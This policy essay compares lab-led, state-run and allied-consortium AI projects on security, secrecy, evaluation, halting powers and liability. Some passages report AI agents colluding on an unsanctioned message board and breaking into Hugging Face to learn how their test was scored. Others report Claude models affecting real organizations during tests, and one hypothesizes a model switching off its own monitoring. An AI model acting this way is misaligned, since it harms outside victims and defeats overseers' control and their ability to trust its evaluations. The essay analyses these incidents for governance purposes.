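Frontier model weights are easier to protect because they take up terabytes of storage. If the only link out of a secure system carried one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a single terabyte, and security staff would have that long to notice. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in May 2025.

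### Where developers stand now

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, the level at which a developer can reliably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. Developers have probably improved since then. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. The estimate is one person's guess, and companies do not publish their security levels, so it is weak evidence of where they stood in December 2026.

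There is no public sign that any developer has reached SL5. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for such a data center, appeared only in 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. Belfield expected that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. So even in the lab-led version, a developer that wanted to keep out the most capable states would probably have to give its own government access.

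### Why training methods are harder to guard

Better methods let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of progress could match a model with an eighth of the computing power. In theory, this would more than cancel the fivefold American lead over China in computing capacity, but China would gain much less in practice because its developers already have good methods.

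Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which methods could leak. The experts they consulted thought that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could make effective use of human spies and careless staff. An employee might accidentally give away a method at a conference. Good computer security does little to prevent this, so the study puts most weight on dividing the work into compartments so that few people know all of it.

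Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 63% if 1,000 people know the method and about 5% if only 50 do.

Tighter security makes research harder. At the two highest security levels, a developer might need shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Researchers would also catch fewer of one another's mistakes. A developer could reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and its methods at a lower level if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights.

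### Clearances and the limits of classification

A security clearance is an official judgment that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. To see particular information at that level, the holder must also need it for a particular job, and the most sensitive programs require separate permission. Someone who leaks classified information can go to prison, whereas an employee who leaks a trade secret more often faces dismissal or a lawsuit.

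Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot classify a company's research at will. A state-run project's work would meet this test from the start, but a private developer's work would usually meet it only if done under a government contract. The order also exempts basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

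A 1951 law goes further, but only for patents. It lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the inventor did the work privately. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had such an order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Academics protested, and officials withdrew the order within months.

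### Secret from birth

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, data on how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fuel is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whether or not that person works for the government. It stays secret until officials act to make it public. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a private Australian company's method for enriching uranium with lasers.

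Courts have never fully tested the rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so the appeals court did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

Congress would have to pass a new statute to apply anything like this to AI. A law that made all methods for improving frontier models secret from birth would be very hard to define or enforce. Nuclear weapons research had few civilian uses and needed government-controlled materials, while the same AI training method can improve a cyberweapon or a customer service chatbot. Researchers around the world already publish such methods. Courts would probably also object, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

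A narrow law would have a better chance. It could cover, for example, methods that can break encryption banks and hospitals still use, and require officials to review each restriction after a few months. It would leave most AI research unrestricted, but it would not protect a developer's lead.

### Foreign researchers

A broad secrecy law would also shut out much of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those educated abroad have since become citizens, and the count includes university researchers, so it does not show how many employees a frontier developer would lose.

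Non-citizens with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to classified work, but only up to "secret", the middle of the three main levels, and not to nuclear weapons data, intelligence or communications security. The government can make larger exceptions when it wants someone badly enough. Enrico Fermi, for example, was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

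The government similarly relaxed its export controls of June 2026, which at first covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, a Commerce Department letter two weeks later exempted those employees, and the foreign employees of trusted partners, from the controls on Mythos 5 but not from those on Fable 5.

### The pause in cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its discoveries about cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little danger.

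More worryingly, at least three developers then told the government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The developers had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

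VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but they did not mention a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates could help a rival work out how fast the models are improving.

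The companies did tell the public how to respond. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. The NSA had urged a faster switch three days earlier. A bank can make the switch without knowing how the attack works, so there was a good case for keeping the method secret.

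The case for stopping the research is weaker. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that no one can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, an adversary may find a weakness before defenders do.

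The joint statement gives her argument some support. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so another developer with similar models could probably find them too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

Supporters of the pause can answer that each new result is one more thing for spies to steal while most organizations still use their old encryption. But switching will take many months even for OpenAI and Anthropic, so a short pause would end before most others had finished, and a long one would give foreign developers time to catch up. Letting a small team continue under strict security would leave less to steal and still keep the people who defend against attacks informed.

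Geo News reports that the NSA is considering tighter rules, which might require people in the AI industry to have clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might give the agency the first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work after the government classified it. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

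A first look would also put the NSA in a conflict of interest, since it can use a weakness to spy for as long as nobody fixes it. The agency reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Hackers then obtained and published its tool for exploiting the flaw, and the WannaCry attackers used that tool in May 2017, disrupting British hospitals. This time the NSA warned the public within months, but a law that gave it the first look should also set a deadline for telling the people who have to fix the weakness.

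### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy can make a project more dangerous for its own staff. During the Manhattan Project, engineers at Oak Ridge did not know that enriched uranium can start a chain reaction in far smaller amounts when dissolved in water than as dry metal. They were storing it in dangerous amounts when the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and noticed. Los Alamos then sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger, which meant telling the engineers things the Army had kept from them.

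A frontier developer can get the same kind of help from outside evaluators only if the evaluators can see the models and the results. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's handling of encryption. The reviews may have stopped dangerous releases, but outside scientists cannot tell whether the tests were any good.

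Companies keep secrets from outsiders too. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

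The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. They feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

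Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared and the evidence is presumably confidential. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a disclosure rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the evaluator, before an investigation starts, on what its staff may show and who decides doubtful cases.

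In a state-run project, employees who took their concerns to an outside evaluator like METR could be committing a crime unless its staff had clearances and permission. They could still go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Congress could also require the project to admit a few cleared evaluators from outside the agency that runs it.

### Sharing secrets with allies

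A consortium has to share technical information with its members, but US export rules can forbid this, even inside the United States. For example, a German engineer at a shared data center in Texas might need a US license to read the training code, even if Germany had helped pay for it.

It is unclear how far the rules reach. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading of the June letter to Anthropic, a company might need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems. On a narrower reading, the Commerce Department was concerned only with what those particular models could do in a cyberattack. A consortium could not safely rely on the narrower reading, because the department could send it a similar letter with little warning.

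The members would therefore need an exemption in US law before they started work. Getting one can take years. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS defense partnership in September 2021, but the broad American exemption from arms export rules took effect only in September 2024, and it still left out a list of sensitive technologies. In three years, frontier training runs growing fivefold a year would become 125 times larger. Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946 and did not allow full cooperation again until 1958.

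Forethought's tiers, with full technical access for a few close allies and a more limited membership for the rest, might look like this in practice:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Cleared staff from a few close allies | Training methods, dangerous findings and full test results |
| Officials from other members | Test results, the schedule of training runs and warnings about weaknesses |
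| Other countries in good standing | The finished model, through a service with safeguards |

Each country added to the top tier brings more people who could leak a method, so the United States would want to keep that tier small. Intelligence agencies commonly forbid partners from passing on a secret without permission from the country that supplied it. Under such a rule, British staff might learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to warn Germany. The charter should let any member with full access pass a safety warning to all other members, even if the warning has to leave out technical details.

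## Assigning responsibility for safety: who tests, who can stop, who answers for harm

A safety warning helps only if the people who receive it can act on it. In a lab-led project, the company runs most of the tests, makes most of the decisions and can be taken to court if its model does harm. A president could stop a state-run project with one order, and an allied consortium could use testers from several countries. But people harmed by either of these projects would find it harder to get compensation than people harmed by a company's model.

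### What METR found at Anthropic

Frontier developers write their own rules on which abilities make a model dangerous and what safeguards it then needs, and they do most of the testing. Anthropic calls its rules the Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes reports on the risks that remain. Much of its August *Risk Report* (2026) deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Claude, which belongs to the model family being tested, also reviewed the assessment.

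METR published an outside review on October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

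A more capable model could therefore invalidate METR's conclusion even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it did neither.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more freedom. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

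METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself and had updated the one for automated research since its previous report.

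Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

More access would not solve every problem, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A good score on a safety benchmark may mean only that the model learned to do well on that benchmark. A second tester who uses the same methods could easily repeat the first one's mistake.

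### Government testers

Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit like METR may lack. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is mainly responsible for this testing. The White House has also created a process for reviewing frontier models before wide release. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the White House described the process in general terms to a handful of companies but did not publish the details. Civil society groups asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

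In a state-run project, these testers would answer to the same president who had ordered the model. Allied testers would be more independent, because the president could not dismiss them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could test a consortium's models if the other members gave it access.

Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

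### What a company's board can stop

A company's directors can overrule the chief executive to stop a training run or a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation can also halt a release.

Companies sometimes slow down. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed a release for a safety review and would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. According to Cotra, Anthropic also reported slowing the stage of training in which models practice tasks and receive rewards.

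A voluntary promise to stop is easy to withdraw. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticized the change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarizes Amodei's defense that the company needed flexibility and had made other costly choices for safety, such as strict biological safeguards. Amodei also argues that a company has more influence over the industry's standards if it stays at the frontier. This argument is a reason to keep up with rivals, which makes a unilateral stop less likely.

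### Two bills on blocking models

The main AI safety bill before Congress in October 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. Under that draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

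The Commerce Department could block a model under Anthropic's draft bill only by convincing a federal court that a disaster above the bill's threshold (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) was foreseeable and imminent. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

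Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill would make a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would, and arguably harder than it is today. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin notes that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from not issuing one. The draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

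Court review would protect a company from an order without published reasons, like the one Anthropic received in June. Anthropic had publicly asked for more than its draft bill contains. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes penalties, based on a developer's worldwide revenue, to back the government's power to block a model. According to Quartz (2026), that proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), said the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law. He also promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

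The standard of proof is a more serious weakness. If experts have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, the department will rarely be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. A law could instead require the developer to show that a model is safe enough before release, as drug companies must for a new medicine. That would stop more of the dangerous models but also delay more of the harmless ones.

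Congress may pass a different bill. In September, sources told Gold that only a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

### A failed test a month before a rival's release

Suppose a model tries to switch off its own monitoring in one of every 1,000 test runs. Its engineers need three months to fix the fault, and a rival will probably release a similar model in one month. If customers gave the unfixed model a million tasks a day and it behaved as it had in the tests, it would try to switch off its monitoring about 1,000 times a day.

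In the lab-led version, the chief executive could release the model two months after the rival's, or release it on time to a short list of approved customers. The board could insist on waiting, but the company would lose business and could not be sure that the rival's model was any safer. Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator might report the fault, and the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge that the fault could cause a catastrophe. The rival's plans would weaken the government's case, because the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer, which would be greater if its customers could soon switch to the rival. The company would probably release the model in some form. If a law made both companies pass the same test first, the company would lose much less business by waiting.

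If the leading American developers were merged into a state-run project, its rival would probably be Chinese. The project's director could hold back a model that failed a safety test without worrying about customers, and the president could confirm the decision in a day. But the president would also hear from generals who wanted the model before China had one. If the president overruled the testers, voters might never learn about the failed test. Requiring a second official to approve each release would help only if that official saw the test result.

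**Allied consortium.** Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would at first have enough votes to deploy the model on its own. If the final treaty also required the consent of six of the nine founders, the allies could delay deployment. A month is a short time for nine governments to study test results, but the model would stay unreleased while they argued. The consortium could still use the model for its own research, which might also be dangerous, and the allies probably could not outvote the United States to prevent this.

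The consortium is the most likely of the three to delay releasing a model, provided it has the six-founder rule, because a deadlock keeps the model off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, the release goes ahead unless the government wins in court.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

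California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Foreseeability also matters in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim has to show that a careful company would have anticipated the danger and done more to prevent it, and that the failure to do so caused the harm.

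In September, METR's president told senators about patterns of risk across the whole industry (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), so developers will find it harder to call the next such incident a surprise.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organizations take part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A victim could sue both Anthropic and the partner and let the court divide the blame. Anthropic found the fourth case while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, so outside evaluation can also help victims learn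 who harmed them.

After the British institute's test, a victim might have a claim against the government as well as Anthropic. Since 1947, British law has let people sue the government for negligence much as they would a private employer.

### Suing a state-run project

People can sue the US government only where Congress has waived its sovereign immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgment. A court would probably count releasing a flawed model to stay ahead of China as such a decision. The act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, so a hospital in Canada harmed by the model would have no claim under it.

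People who lived near the nuclear test site in Nevada sued the government, blaming fallout for their cancers. In 1984 a federal judge ruled for some of them, finding that officials had not properly measured people's exposure or warned them of the danger. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because it considered these choices matters of policy, which the policy exception covers. In 1990, almost 40 years after the tests began, Congress created a compensation program that at first paid people who had lived downwind $50,000 each.

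Someone harmed by a contractor-operated project could sue the contractor instead of the government. But the Supreme Court held in 1988 that a military supplier can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal military secrets, which may leave the victim unable to prove the case.

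Congress could write into the law creating the project that victims can claim from a public fund without proving negligence. Similarly, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government covers the liability of its nuclear contractors up to a limit, so victims of an accident do not depend on the contractor's own money.

### Suing an allied consortium

International organizations often have immunity as well. In 2010, United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed almost 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but American courts dismissed the case because a 1946 treaty protects the UN from lawsuits.

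Other international organizations may have less protection. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for Indian villagers who sued the International Finance Corporation over a power plant it helped finance. The court held that international organizations generally have only the immunity of foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities in the United States. The villagers eventually lost because the conduct they complained about had mostly taken place in India. A consortium that sold AI services from Texas might face some lawsuits there, unless its treaty gave it fuller immunity.

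A consortium's treaty could borrow a compensation clause from space law. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. International organizations can accept the same duty. If an organization does not pay within six months after a claim is settled, the injured country can demand the money from the organization's member states.

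After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor crashed in Canada in 1978, Canada claimed cleanup costs under the convention, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. But only governments can bring these claims, and the convention does not cover the launching country's own citizens. An AI treaty would need a separate way for citizens of the responsible country to claim. It would also need rules for proving which model caused the damage, since a hacked computer may hold less obvious evidence than satellite debris.

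### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the Nevada nuclear tests and also assured local people that the tests were safe. It had a similar conflict of interest over nuclear power, because from 1954 the law required it both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to regulate that industry's safety.

In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission decided not to publish a study showing that a reactor accident could be much worse than it had estimated in 1957. It released the papers only in 1973. By then, public hearings had revealed that some of its experts doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems and that managers had discouraged them from saying so.

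Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave the regulation of civilian reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to a separate agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

The government's own weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator's control. The Energy Department continued to own them and oversee much of their safety. Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons sites in 1988, but the board could only make recommendations. In June 1989 federal agents raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine.

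In a state-run AI project, the government would be both owner and regulator, as it was at the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. Congress could give an outside agency the power to halt a training run, but the agency would need protection from the president. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said the president had given no cause.

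The other two versions have milder conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and under Anthropic's draft it would also decide whether to take an American developer to court. In a consortium, the governments that voted on a release would own shares in the model and profit from its sales. They could reduce this conflict by giving inspectors a fixed budget and letting them report directly to the members' parliaments.

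### Mandatory testing without a joint project

Governments can also demand safety tests without building a model together. On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Under their proposal, UN members would consider a new international body to check compliance and bring countries together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

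The signatories include Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Australia, four of the nine founders in Forethought's plan. They could start by making tests a condition of selling AI in their own countries, which would not require voting shares or a data center. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, though developers can do much of the testing themselves. The companies would remain private, so victims could sue them without having to overcome a government's immunity.

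But the statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. Without the United States and China, the signatories could keep a model out of their markets but could not stop its developer from training it or using it at home. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.
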